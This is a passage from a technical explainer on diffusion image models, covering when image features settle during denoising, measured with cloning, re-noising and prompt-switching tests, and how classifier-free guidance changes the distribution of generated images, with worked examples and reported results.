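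Real images may not divide so neatly. In *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes*, Garnier-Brun, Biroli and colleagues (2026) studied artificial data with clusters inside clusters at every scale. A denoising path through this data commits to one branch after another, each finer than the last, over noise levels that can differ by orders of magnitude. After the last branching, denoising only narrows down the image within the final cluster. They used an exact denoiser, and they argue that a trained network's errors would add excess probability at the boundaries between branches. If that also happens with photographs, small network errors near a boundary may determine the content of some images.

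### New humps and individual paths

The noise level at which a second hump appears in the distribution need not be the level at which individual paths commit. If +1 is three times as common as −1, a criterion that Bozorgnia gives for unequal weights puts the second hump's appearance at about σ = 0.70, instead of 1. Until then, the distribution has a single hump that drifts towards +1, even though a quarter of runs will end at −1. With three equally likely images at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the distribution has four humps over a narrow range of noise levels, and the middle one doesn't correspond to any image.

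Bozorgnia instead treats commitment as a division of the noisy states at each noise level by where they will end. With a deterministic sampler, each state has one definite endpoint, so the states fall into regions with boundaries between them. With a stochastic sampler, each state has only a probability of reaching each endpoint, but one can draw a boundary where two endpoints are equally likely. The deterministic and stochastic boundaries coincide in the symmetric two-image model, but not when one image is more common.

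At x = −5 and σ = 5, with +1 still three times as common as −1, the prior odds of 3 to 1 are multiplied by exp(2x/σ²) = exp(−0.4). This gives odds of about 2 to 1, so an exact stochastic sampler finishes at +1, a dog on the right, about 67 percent of the time. From the same state, the deterministic sampler always finishes at −1, a dog on the left. It keeps every point at the same percentile, so the lowest 25 percent of noisy states must end at −1, and x = −5 is below the 25th percentile, which is about −2.9.

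### Re-noising and restarting

One way to test when a feature is settled is re-noising, which adds random noise to a finished image up to a chosen level and then denoises it again. If a dog on the left of the image stays there in nearly every repeat, information about its position survives that much noise. The test doesn't need the original denoising path. It works with both deterministic and stochastic samplers because the added noise differs each time.

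The cloning test starts from a noisy state saved during generation and runs two or more independent continuations from it. If the continuations nearly always agree on a feature, that feature was already settled in the saved state. The test needs a stochastic sampler because deterministic continuations from the same state are identical. The two-image model shows how the results differ. The last two columns are averages over the noisy states at that noise level, and the second follows from x = 1 alone.

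| Noise level σ | Stochastic run from x = 1 ends at +1 | Two stochastic continuations agree | Re-noising, then deterministic denoising, returns the same image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56% | 55% | 63% |
| 1 | 88% | 78% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 97% | 98% |

An exact stochastic sampler would reverse the noising process, so re-noising would give the same average agreement as cloning. Li and Chen expect re-noising to give somewhat lower commitment thresholds in practice because the added noise can change a feature. The two tests could also differ because trained networks are not exact.

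Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, ran a large version of the cloning test on a CIFAR-10 model trained by Karras and colleagues. Khilar paused the denoising of 320 images at 12 noise levels and restarted each image 12 times from every level, for 46,080 restarts in total. A separate classifier, 98.4 percent accurate on real test images, labelled the results. Khilar treated an image's class as settled once no more than one restart in 12 gave a different class from the original run, provided this stayed true at all lower noise levels.

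Whether the image would show a vehicle or an animal settled below a median noise level of 2.4. The exact class settled below 1.1. The pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so both happened while there was still more noise than image. The order was clear, but the exact levels depend on how strict one is. Khilar also took pairs of classes and counted how often restarts crossed over from one to the other. These are the median noise levels below which the cross-over rate stayed under three different limits:

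| Cross-over limit | Vehicle or animal pair | Two vehicles | Two animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.16 | 1.61 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 3.15 | 2.60 | 1.52 |
| 20% | 5.29 | 4.01 | 3.02 |

Khilar compared these levels with those found by looking for a second hump in the distribution, a method that takes less compute but, unlike the restarts, doesn't show when individual paths settle on a class. The two methods put the 45 pairs of classes in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.88, but gave different timings. Looking for humps requires choosing a scale that measures, for example, how cat-like or dog-like an image is, and changing that scale shifted the noise level at which the humps appeared by a median factor of 4.5.

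The model in the experiment also produced horses and automobiles too often and birds and deer too rarely. When Khilar reweighted the real images to match the model's class proportions, the patterns of commitment matched closely. Using only 256 steps roughly doubled the imbalance compared with more careful sampling, so an image may show a horse partly because of the step settings. An older model was much more imbalanced, with frogs making up 19 percent of its images. Even compared with real images reweighted to match its class proportions, it committed at noise levels about 20 percent lower.

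Newer architectures seem to show separate commitment times as well. *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap* (2026) ran a variant of the cloning test on a diffusion transformer. Two copies with slightly different noise influenced each other up to a chosen step and then continued independently. The researchers set DDIM's η to 1 so that fresh noise could separate the copies, and estimated separate commitment times for large-scale and small-scale content.

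Khilar's method for finding when an image's class is settled could also be used for the dog's position. This would mean saving the noisy states from that run, restarting denoising 12 times from each one, and counting for each state how often the dog ends up on the left. With 12 noise levels, one picture would take 144 restarts.

### Steering near a boundary

Even a deterministic path can pass through places where a small push changes the result. In *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics*, Sakamoto and Sakamoto (2026) looked for these places geometrically. Most noisy states have a single closest realistic image, and denoising at low noise moves towards it. Some states have two or more images tied for closest, and the paper calls the set of these states a projection caustic. In the two-image model, this set is the single point x = 0.

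Near a caustic, the weights on the competing images change quickly. The probability of +1 rises from 25 to 75 percent between x = −0.55σ² and x = 0.55σ². This band extends from −0.55 to 0.55 at σ = 1 and from −0.14 to 0.14 at σ = 0.5, so the change gets sharper as the noise falls.

Nobody can map the caustics of real photographs, so the researchers built a detector that looks for their effect on the sampler. Let u(x) be the direction of the sampler's next update, scaled to length 1. The detector moves the state a small distance h forwards and backwards along a random direction z and computes

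‖u(x + hz) − u(x − hz)‖ / 2h

A large value means nearly identical states are heading in different directions. The detector also evaluates each state as if it were already at low noise, which can reveal a boundary further along the path.

To check the detector's profile, Sakamoto and Sakamoto added noise to five CIFAR-10 denoising paths, one window of steps at a time. The profile's correlation with the visible change in the final image was between 0.85 and 0.97. The relationship was weaker in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the average rank correlation over 30 runs had a magnitude of 0.58. For one of the six prompts, a mixture of a mountain and a lion, the relationship was reversed.

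They then tried to turn CIFAR-10 images into airplanes with classifier guidance, which pushes the state in the direction that raises a classifier's score for a chosen class. They generated images in 250 steps, with 25 runs for each condition:

| Where the push acted | Steps with a push | Share of images classified as airplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0.04 |
| All steps | 250 | 1.00 |
| Detected unstable band | about 10 | 0.96–1.00 |
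| Comparison band | 11 | 0.04 |

The range for the unstable band covers four push strengths. The values are fractions of 25 runs, so 0.04 is one airplane and 0.96 is 24. Pushes in the comparison band changed the images about as much, on a measure of visible difference, but did not produce more airplanes. So the result depended heavily on which steps received the push.

The class had probably settled before either the unstable band or the comparison band. The unstable band covers times 30 to 70 on a scale from 0, a clean image, to 1,000. On this model's standard noise schedule, that corresponds to noise levels of only about 0.11 to 0.24, and the comparison band corresponds to about 0.64 to 0.81. Khilar found that the exact class in a different CIFAR-10 model had usually settled by the time the noise fell to 1.1. If the same holds here, the experiment shows that a strong enough push can overturn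 a class that random draws would no longer change.

The scores may also be misleading, because classifier guidance optimises an image for a classifier, and near the end of denoising it may do that through small changes that a person wouldn't recognise as an airplane. How much this matters depends on how independent the scoring classifier is from the guiding one. There was also only one comparison band. Bands between σ = 1 and σ = 2.4, where Khilar found that the broad and exact classes settle, would be a harder test of the detector.

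Sakamoto and Sakamoto used the same detector to choose when to switch prompts in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They started with "a golden retriever running in a meadow" and switched to a prompt for an erupting volcano when the detector indicated commitment. The final image still showed a retriever, but with volcanic or lava-like elements. When they reversed the order of the prompts, the image showed a volcano with dog-like features. For this one pair of prompts, the first prompt set the main subject and the second could still add to it.

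### Changing the prompt partway

In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) switched prompts on a much larger scale, using about 800 concept descriptions, 100 seeds and five models, including SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 [dev]. A run might begin with "a realistic photo of a person" and switch to "a realistic photo of an old person" at a chosen step. A vision-language model then checked whether the person in the finished image was old. Repeating this for every step gives a curve of how often the added concept appears, depending on when the prompt was switched.

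The researchers recorded the latest point at which adding a feature still worked half the time, on a scale from 1 at the start of denoising to 0 at the end. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to be added early. Age and gender could usually be added until about the middle, and accessories such as glasses could be added the latest of the human features. The latest point for accessories was 0.46 in Stable Diffusion 2.1, 0.41 in SDXL and 0.53 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 0.69 for physical traits in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

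Flow-matching models needed additions earlier than the older diffusion models did. Part of that difference may arise because timing was measured by progress through the steps rather than by the amount of noise. Two models can have quite different noise levels halfway through their steps, so the results don't establish that features settle at higher noise in flow-matching models.

Context had a large effect on how late a concept could be added to the prompt. A horse in a living room had to be added earlier than a cat in a living room. Medical scrubs could be added later when the scene was a hospital than when it was a street, while a suit could be added later on the street. A baby could be added later at a playground than at a bus stop. This may be because, by Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a concept depend on both the evidence in the noisy state and how common the concept is in that kind of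 scene. A partly formed living room makes a horse unlikely, so the new prompt needs more of the denoising path to produce one.

No single switching time applies to both adding and removing a concept, either. When the researchers switched from "old person" to "person", removal tended to fail much earlier in denoising than insertion did. They suggest that the first prompt has already moved the state towards the concept by then. An attribute that can't be removed after a certain step may still be possible to add after that step in a run that started without it.

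These experiments measure how late in denoising a change of prompt can still affect the image. That time depends on the new wording and on how strongly classifier-free guidance applies it. The experiments don't show when a feature would have settled under an unchanged prompt. To make insertion measurable, Sammani and colleagues discarded seeds that already produced the concept under the original prompt, so their curves describe only images that would have lacked the concept without the prompt change.

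*Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) combined two subjects by switching from one prompt to the other during denoising, keeping the seed fixed. When the subjects looked very different, an early switch could almost erase the first, and a late switch left too little of the second. The best step for the switch varied widely between prompt pairs.

### Outline first, details later

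It is often said that diffusion models draw the outline first and fill in the details later. For one kind of data, this can be worked out exactly. Wang and Vastola (2023), in *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, solved the deterministic sampler's equation for data with a normal distribution. Choose coordinates so that the data's mean is zero and its principal directions vary independently, and let λ be the variance in one of those directions. The denoised estimate in that direction is

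D = x · λ/(λ + σ²)

Put this into the sampler's equation and it becomes dx/dσ = xσ/(λ + σ²), whose solution is proportional to √(λ + σ²). The estimate, as a fraction of the value it will finally reach, is therefore

√(λ/(λ + σ²))

Features appear in order of variance, largest first. Along each direction, the estimate reaches 71 percent of its final value when the noise level σ falls to the direction's standard deviation, √λ. At σ = 1, for example, the estimate has reached 98 percent of its final value for a feature with a standard deviation of 5, but only 10 percent for one with a standard deviation of 0.1.

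The Gaussian formula has no term for a feature's size. Outlines come first in photographs because broad patterns, such as a bright sky above dark land, vary more from picture to picture than fine textures do. *Dynamic Frequency Modulation for Controllable Text-driven Image Generation* (2026) describes this in terms of spatial frequency, where low frequencies correspond to broad patterns and high frequencies to fine detail. Natural images have much more power at low frequencies, so adding noise hides fine detail first, and denoising recovers it last. If every training picture had the same layout but a strongly contrasting fine pattern that varied between pictures, the formula would put the fine pattern first.

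The formula also implies that each feature's final value in this model is its standard deviation times the corresponding part of the starting noise, suitably scaled. The deterministic sampler therefore fixes the finest detail at the start, long before it becomes visible in the denoised estimate. Wang and Vastola found that the Gaussian solution closely predicted the early part of the path in trained models. Later, the data's separate clusters matter more, and a single normal distribution can't represent a choice between them.

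Measurements on trained models mostly agree with this order. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) tracked how much of each frequency band's final content was present in the denoised estimate. Low frequencies formed early, while high frequencies developed gradually and were complete only at the very end.

*Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) shows experimentally that the network can largely do without fine detail early in denoising. During generation, the researchers kept replacing the high-frequency part of the noisy state with the original noise until the point when, according to their theory, that frequency would become useful. With a strict setting, the finished images were almost indistinguishable from ordinary ones. When the researchers held the noise in place for longer, the images became blurred and distorted, and the lettering "SCHOOLBUS"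 came out as "CHOOLBUS", because the network lacked high-frequency information while it could still form the letters.

The rule is less reliable for categories and concepts than for spatial frequencies. Khilar points out that a noisy image may already be unable to become an "automobile" while it could still become a "truck" or a "deer". In that case, the distinction between two kinds of vehicle is settled before the broader one between vehicle and animal. Sammani and colleagues found that "horse" and "cat" had to be introduced into the prompt at different times, even though the two animals take up similar amounts of space in a living room.

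Style is another exception, or at least a reason to be careful when comparing tests. In the prompt-switching study, it was among the first features to become fixed. But Sakamoto and Sakamoto injected random noise at different steps while generating a picture of a dog with Mount Fuji behind it in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Noise at early steps gave cartoon-like results, and the results became cinematic only when the noise came roughly midway through the run. Mount Fuji stayed behind the dog every time, so in this picture noise could still change the style at steps where it no longer changed the composition.

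## How does guidance change what the model generates?

The prompt's influence on the denoised estimates is often too weak on its own, and the picture may come out muddled or lack something in the prompt. Guidance strengthens that influence by altering the denoised estimate at each step. It also changes colour, variety and composition in ways nobody requested, so it may partly explain why a dog stands on the left.

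### From Bayes' rule to the formula

Let c be the prompt. At a given noise level σ, let p(x) be the distribution of noisy states for all images, and p(x|c) the distribution for images that fit the prompt. Bayes' rule says that p(x|c) = p(x)p(c|x)/p(c). Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to x removes p(c), which doesn't depend on x:

∇ log p(x|c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c|x)

The gradient ∇ points in the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The gradient of log p(x) has a name of its own, the score, and it equals (D − x)/σ², so a network that gives the denoised estimate also gives the score. Write D_u for the unconditional estimate, made without the prompt, and D_c for the conditional estimate, made with it. The equation becomes

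D_c = D_u + σ² ∇ log p(c|x)

The last term needs only a classifier that can judge how well a noisy image fits the prompt. Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol built classifier guidance on this idea in 2021. They also multiplied the classifier's term by a guidance scale w:

D_w = D_u + wσ² ∇ log p(c|x)

Bayes' rule justifies only a guidance weight of w = 1. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes using larger values as a common heuristic when samples don't match the prompt well enough.

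Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans then found a way to do without the classifier. By the equation for D_c, the classifier's term σ² ∇ log p(c|x) is just D_c − D_u, which gives the formula for classifier-free guidance:

D_w = D_u + w(D_c − D_u)

One network can produce the estimates both with and without the prompt if training omits the prompt from a random share of the examples. At w = 1, the formula gives the estimate with the prompt. Above 1, it goes past that estimate, further away from the one without the prompt.

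Guidance can greatly improve images. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* reports that guidance at w = 1.5 lowers the FID of DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates images of ImageNet classes, from 9.62 to 2.27.

### Negative prompts and outside scores

A negative prompt describes what the image should not contain. The model's estimate for this prompt replaces the unconditional estimate, so the formula becomes D_neg + w(D_c − D_neg), and each step moves away from the unwanted description. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) writes the same rule as the positive prediction plus φ times the difference, so its φ is w − 1. Such differences in notation are common, so a scale of 2 in one paper can be a scale of 3 in another.

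Guidance can use the gradient of any differentiable function that scores an image, not only a classifier or a prompt, to push the state towards higher scores. The scoring function is then part of the explanation for the resulting image. *Localize, Understand, Collaborate* (2024) adds the gradient of such a function to the noise prediction in a tool for dragging parts of a picture to new positions. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) uses two classifier gradients at once, one computed on the noisy state and the other on the denoised estimate.

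### A push beyond any data point

In the model with two possible images, suppose the prompt asks for +1, a dog on the right. The conditional estimate is always 1, since only one image fits. Take a state on the wrong side, x = −2 at σ = 2. The unconditional estimate is tanh(−2/4) = −0.46, and with w = 3 the guided estimate is

D_w = −0.46 + 3 × (1 + 0.46) = 3.92

No image in the data is close to 3.92. The guided estimate only sets the direction and size of the next step. Unlike the denoised estimate, it is not an average of possible clean images.

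Here is the rest of that run, with very small steps, next to a run that uses the same prompt without extra guidance:

| Noise level σ | Guided state | Unconditional estimate | Guided estimate | Unguided state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.00 | −0.46 | 3.92 | −2.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 2.01 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1.00 | | | 1.00 |

The push fades because D_c − D_u is 1 − tanh(x/σ²), which is twice the probability that the clean image is −1. Once the noisy state clearly belongs to +1, the estimates with and without the prompt agree, so guidance has no difference to amplify. Both runs finish at the same image, so here guidance changed only the path.

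A negative prompt can instead push the result far outside the data. If the unwanted image is −1, its estimate is −1 at every noise level, so the guided estimate is always −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, and the run ends there. A real network is unlikely to go that far, because at low noise it mostly reproduces the image it receives, whatever the prompt.

Real classes also contain many different images. Suppose the clean values in each class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, centred on −1 or +1. Noise adds to this variance of 0.25, so a class at noise level σ has the same distribution as a single point at noise level √(σ² + 0.25). The paths are therefore the same as in the table, except that they stop at the row for 0.5. The unguided run ends at 0.25 and the guided one at 0.88. A run that starts from x = 1 in the top row, at the centre of its class, stays at 1 without guidance but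 ends at 1.21 with it. Guidance moves both endpoints outwards and reduces the gap between them from 0.75 to 0.33.

Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2026), in *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance*, studied these two effects for two normally distributed classes in many dimensions, assuming a perfect denoiser and a stochastic sampler. Both effects disappear when there are enough dimensions and the classes are well separated. Guidance then moves samples towards the requested class faster, but the class's own pull soon dominates, and guided paths rejoin the unguided ones. In their simulation with 200 dimensions, the spread of the samples stayed at 1.00 even under very strong guidance. With 5 dimensions, it fell from 1.00 to 0.83.

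Guidance does harm images in practice, although this argument implies that it shouldn't because they have thousands of dimensions. In *Angle Domain Guidance*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 3.5's finished latents grew larger in magnitude as the guidance scale rose, and that larger latents decoded into more saturated colours. They also proved, for a mixture of normally distributed classes, that guidance moves samples of an outlying class further out than unguided sampling would from the same starting noise. Real prompts may describe classes that overlap much more than the high-dimensional theory allows, and trained networks aren't perfect denoisers. Pavasovic and colleagues acknowledge that a theory with a perfect denoiser also can't explain why standard guidance makes images look better.

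### The tilted distribution

A common belief is that guided images follow the tilted distribution, which is proportional to

p(x|c)^w p(x)^(1−w)

The tilted distribution is proportional to p(x)p(c|x)^w, so it favours images that a classifier would confidently match to the prompt. At any single noise level, the guided estimate gives the score of the tilted noisy distribution, and *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) describes guidance in this way. But *Cola2* (2026) points out that the equivalence holds for the score at one instant and not for the final samples.

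The order of tilting and adding noise matters. In the two-image model, tilting the clean data leaves only +1, so the correct denoised estimate after adding noise is 1 at every noise level. Guidance tilts the noisy distributions instead, and its estimate at x = −2 was 3.92. The sampler therefore follows a sequence of scores that doesn't come from adding noise to any one set of images.

The two-image run still reached +1, but Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, constructed an example in which the final distribution is wrong too. All images together follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, and those that fit the prompt have mean 0 and variance 1. The two denoised estimates are then D_u = 2x/(2 + σ²) and D_c = x/(1 + σ²). With guidance, the deterministic sampler's equation becomes

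dx/dσ = x[wσ/(1 + σ²) + (1 − w)σ/(2 + σ²)]

and its solution is proportional to (1 + σ²)^(w/2) · (2 + σ²)^((1−w)/2). Followed from very high noise down to zero, this gives samples with variance 2^(1−w). For the standard stochastic sampler, Bradley and Nakkiran derived a variance of (2 − 2^(2−2w))/(2w − 1). The tilted distribution has variance 2/(w + 1).

| Guidance scale w | Tilted distribution | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
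|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.016 |

When w is above 1, neither sampler produces the tilted distribution, and both give less variety than that distribution would. The two samplers also produce different distributions from each other, although they produce the same one without guidance. With guidance, the choice of sampler can therefore change how common a feature is, as well as which starting noise leads to it.

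Their second example shows that the error isn't only one of scale. The data form two clusters, centred on −3 and 3 with variance 1, and the prompt selects one of them. The clusters are far enough apart that tilting barely changes the selected one, but both guided samplers shifted its mean, and the deterministic one also made it lopsided.

### Denoising and sharpening in turn

Bradley and Nakkiran offer another interpretation of the guided stochastic sampler, splitting each very small step into two operations. The first, the predictor, is a deterministic denoising step that uses the prompt but no extra guidance. The second, the corrector, is a step of Langevin dynamics, a method that moves a state towards higher probability while adding random noise. Many Langevin steps at a fixed noise level would eventually produce samples from the distribution whose score they use.

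The split follows from a little algebra. For the same small drop in noise, the stochastic sampler moves twice as far along the score as the deterministic one, and adds noise. Let s_c and s_u be the scores with and without the prompt, and let s_w = w·s_c + (1 − w)·s_u be the guided score. Then

2s_w = s_c + [(2w − 1)s_c + (2 − 2w)s_u]

The term s_c is the predictor's movement. The bracketed term is the guided score with 2w − 1 in place of w. So guidance at w = 3 denoises as usual and, between denoising steps, moves the sample towards a sharper, tilted distribution with a scale of 5.

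The corrector takes only one step at each noise level, which isn't enough to reach its target distribution. This helps explain why the finished images don't follow a tilted distribution even though every step includes a move towards one. Bradley and Nakkiran compared 200 guided stochastic steps with 100 predictor-corrector pairs in SDXL and judged by eye that the strength of guidance was similar. When they ran more corrector steps at each noise level, image quality tended to improve. With enough of them, SDXL sometimes made good images with no extra guidance.

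Bradley and Nakkiran's proof applies only to the stochastic sampler, in the limit of infinitely small steps. They left open how to extend it to the deterministic sampler, which is more common in practice and makes it easier to study what a particular starting noise contributed. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) covers the deterministic case, but its answer is a correction that builds up along each denoising path.

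### The image from zero noise

In November 2026, Pfrommer and colleagues found an explicit formula for the guided distribution in a case where the prompt allows several distinct kinds of image. Kind k makes up a share πₖ of the images for that prompt and follows a normal distribution with mean μₖ and covariance C, which is the same for every kind. The means are all equally far from a centre m, measured in units of the spread. Without the prompt, the model's images follow a single normal distribution with mean m and covariance C.

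Pfrommer and colleagues chose that last assumption because networks make much worse pictures without a prompt than with one. They take this as a sign that the unconditional network has learned only a crude approximation of its data. The assumption may otherwise look odd, since "all images" ought to be more varied than "dogs on beaches". They also assume a deterministic sampler, starting noise with covariance C, and a network that matches these distributions exactly.

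Under these assumptions, the guided sampler moves each state exactly as an unguided sampler would if the data were magnified. Every mean is w times as far from the centre, and the covariance is w times as large. For the magnified data, though, the starting noise should also have w times the usual variance, and the real sampler starts from ordinary noise. Large values are rarer in ordinary noise, so images that need them become rarer too. The final distribution is therefore the magnified one multiplied by a weight:

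p_w(x|c) = W(x) · Σₖ πₖ N(x; m + w(μₖ − m), wC)

W(x) = w^(n/2) · exp(−(w − 1)‖z‖²/2w)

Here n is the number of dimensions and z is the starting noise that leads to x, with its length measured in units of C. The magnification exaggerates what is distinctive about each kind of image. The weight is largest at z = 0, so as w rises, samples concentrate around the image that the guided sampler would make from starting noise that is all zeros.

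The concentration has a limit, because the factor (w − 1)/2w never exceeds ½ and so the weight never becomes narrower than a normal distribution with variance 1, in units of C. But a rare kind of image can still become rarer, because magnification also moves the kinds further apart. Suppose the prompt puts the dog on the right in 75 percent of images and on the left in 25 percent, and the two positions are represented by normal distributions in one dimension, centred on 3 and −3 with standard deviation 1. The deterministic sampler preserves percentiles, so in the magnified model the dogs on the left come from the lowest quarter of the larger starting noise, below about −0.67√w. Ordinary noise falls below that value 25 percent of the time at w = 1, 12 percent at w = 3 and 1 percent at w = 12. If the two positions were equally common to begin with, they would remain so at every w.

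Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) use a similar model in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* but explain the loss differently. At high noise, guidance pulls every state towards w times the average of the images that fit the prompt, and that average is closer to the common kind. Later, when the kinds have separated, a region that leads to the rare kind remains and doesn't shrink as w grows, but few paths are left in it. In the dog example, both explanations describe the same movement, because a path from zero noise heads for the magnified average and ends on the right.

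### Tests on large models

Pfrommer and colleagues tested their predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 Klein, and ImageNet transformers they trained themselves. For each prompt or class, they generated 10,000 images at each guidance scale, using the same starting noises every time. They grouped the unguided latents into clusters and followed each cluster as w rose. The clusters moved away from the unconditional average, as the theory predicts, and showed no net movement along randomly chosen directions. Their distributions also became skewed back towards the centre, which matches the weight W(x).

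Zero starting noise was harder to test because networks never train on anything like it and often turned it into flat or striped pictures. The test instead used ordinary noise without the low frequencies that set the layout (in FLUX.2 Klein, the lowest 24 by 24 of a 32 by 32 grid). This produced typical, centred compositions, and ordinary samples looked more like them as w rose, though some variety remained.

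They also tested a question close to that of the dog's position, using prompts with two plausible outcomes, such as an animal facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. They generated images from 512 starting noises at guidance scales from 1 to 12, and a vision-language model labelled each image. To predict which outcome guidance would favour, the researchers made eight images from noise without low frequencies and counted a prediction only if all eight agreed.

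For prompts that were close to evenly split at w = 1, the predicted outcome became more common as guidance increased, though the other still appeared at high scales. The main results show only the five prompts with the largest increases, so they illustrate the effect without establishing how often it occurs. The starts also weren't exactly zero. The eight images were generated at w = 12, so the test uses strongly guided images to predict the effect of strong guidance. The test can still be used to investigate a single picture. If the dog faces left, and starts without low frequencies also produce dogs facing left, guidance may have helped turn it that way.

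Pfrommer and colleagues point out that distilled models would inherit any such preference. This would apply to FLUX.1 [dev] and other models with distilled guidance, and a user couldn't remove the preference by switching off a separate guidance step.

### Averages and contrasts

The closed-form result requires the conditional and unconditional distributions to have the same covariance, which Pfrommer and colleagues call unrealistic. Li, Wang and Qu (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Mechanisms of Classifier-Free Guidance*, allowed the covariances to differ but gave up the separate kinds of image. In their model, images that fit the prompt follow one normal distribution, with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c, and all images follow another, with mean μ_u and covariance Σ_u. If S = Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹ for each covariance, where I is the identity matrix, the difference that guidance amplifies is

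D_c − D_u = (I − S_u)(μ_c − μ_u) + (S_c − S_u)(x − μ_c)

The first term pushes every image of the class in roughly the same direction, from the overall average towards the class average. The second term depends on the noisy state, and therefore on the starting noise. It strengthens patterns that vary more within the class than across all images, and weakens those that vary less. Li and colleagues call these positive and negative contrastive components, respectively.

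The effect on variety is easy to calculate if both means are zero and a pattern has variance λ_c in the class and λ_u overall. The solution to Bradley and Nakkiran's example then generalises to a final variance of

λ_c · (λ_c/λ_u)^(w−1)

With λ_c = 1 and λ_u = 2, guidance at w = 3 cuts the variance from 1 to 0.25. With the values swapped, it raises the variance from 2 to 8. Guidance can therefore make images of a class more alike in their backgrounds while exaggerating differences in features specific to that class.

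Li and colleagues think unguided images often look poor because the network doesn't separate the classes enough. An unguided model made pictures with very similar structure when given the same starting noise and different class labels. The FID between pairs of classes was lower for unguided images than for training images, and guidance raised it.

The linear model approximates a trained network well at high and moderate noise, from roughly σ = 80 down to 4, and in that range linear guidance had much the same effect as real guidance. At lower noise, the effects of linear and real guidance diverge. The linear model is therefore better suited to explaining changes in layout or overall colour than changes in fine detail.

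### Decision boundaries

Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, argue that guidance works by keeping denoising paths away from decision boundaries, where a classifier can't tell which class a state belongs to. Classes mix there, so the network has trouble learning them and is more likely to generate bad images.

Zhao and Schwing trained small models on one-dimensional data with clusters around −1 and 1. Without extra guidance, the conditional denoising paths were nearly straight, but with a large guidance scale they bent away from zero. In classifier guidance, replacing a nonlinear classifier with a linear one changed the paths completely, even with the same starting noise and diffusion model. At a guidance scale of w = 1, many samples then ended up in the wrong class.

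This explains why guided images are less ambiguous, but it doesn't fully describe the push. In the two-image model, the push always points towards the requested image and is strongest on the wrong side of the boundary. From x = −2, it carried the state towards the boundary and then across it. The direct evidence is also limited to very simple data. The abstract of the conference version, *Studying Classifier Free Guidance From a Classifier Centric Perspective* (2026), presents the finding as one about 1D data.

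### A weaker model as the guide

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, trace the gain in image quality from guidance to the network's errors. Training heavily penalises a model that gives too little probability to any real image, so a network of limited capacity spreads its probability too widely and produces some unrealistic samples. The unconditional network has a harder task and spreads its probability even more widely. One of their ImageNet models, EDM2-S, had an FID of 2.56 when it received a class label and 11.67 when it didn't.

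Guidance raises the ratio of the conditional density to the unconditional one. This moves the state towards realistic images because the unconditional density falls off more slowly away from them. On this view, guidance works partly because the unconditional estimate is inaccurate.

To separate this effect from the effect of the prompt, Karras and colleagues invented autoguidance. It uses the same formula, but D_u comes from a smaller, less-trained version of the model that receives the same class label. The two estimates no longer differ in what they are supposed to depict, only in how well they depict it. The table gives FID on 512-pixel ImageNet images, with the guidance scale tuned for each method:

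| Model | No guidance | Classifier-free guidance | Autoguidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, with class label | 2.56 | 2.23 | 1.34 |
| EDM2-XXL, with class label | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| EDM2-S, no class label | 11.67 | not applicable | 3.86 |

The guide for class-conditional EDM2-S was the next smaller model, trained a sixteenth as much. Most of the benefit came from the reduced training.

Karras and colleagues also tested whether the two models have to make the same kind of error. They damaged EDM2-S with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, and its FID rose from 2.56 to 4.98. When they guided it with a copy that had twice as much dropout, the FID returned to 2.55. Guidance also undid the damage when they added extra noise to the inputs of both copies instead. But when one copy had dropout and the other had extra noise, guidance gave no improvement. *In-situ Autoguidance*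 (2025) builds on the idea of compatible errors and creates the weak guide by switching on dropout in the main model. This runs against Karras and colleagues' finding that artificial damage didn't produce a useful guide for an undamaged model.

### Where the accounts conflict

A perfect conditional model wouldn't need guidance to reproduce real images, because ordinary sampling would already give the right distribution. This counts against any explanation of better image quality that assumes exact estimates, and in favour of the one from Karras and colleagues. However, people may prefer images that are clearer and more typical than the training data, and guidance could please them by distorting the distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran think guidance probably does this as well as compensating for the model's errors.

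Zhao and Schwing trained a model on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Its FID was 1.85 at w = 1, and guidance made it steadily worse, to 5.10 at w = 1.75 and 16.34 at w = 4. They conclude that CIFAR-10 classes overlap little, so there are few confusing boundaries to avoid. The account based on network errors fits this result equally well, since a model that already matches its data has few errors to correct. It would also explain why classifier-free guidance improved the larger EDM2 model less than the smaller one.

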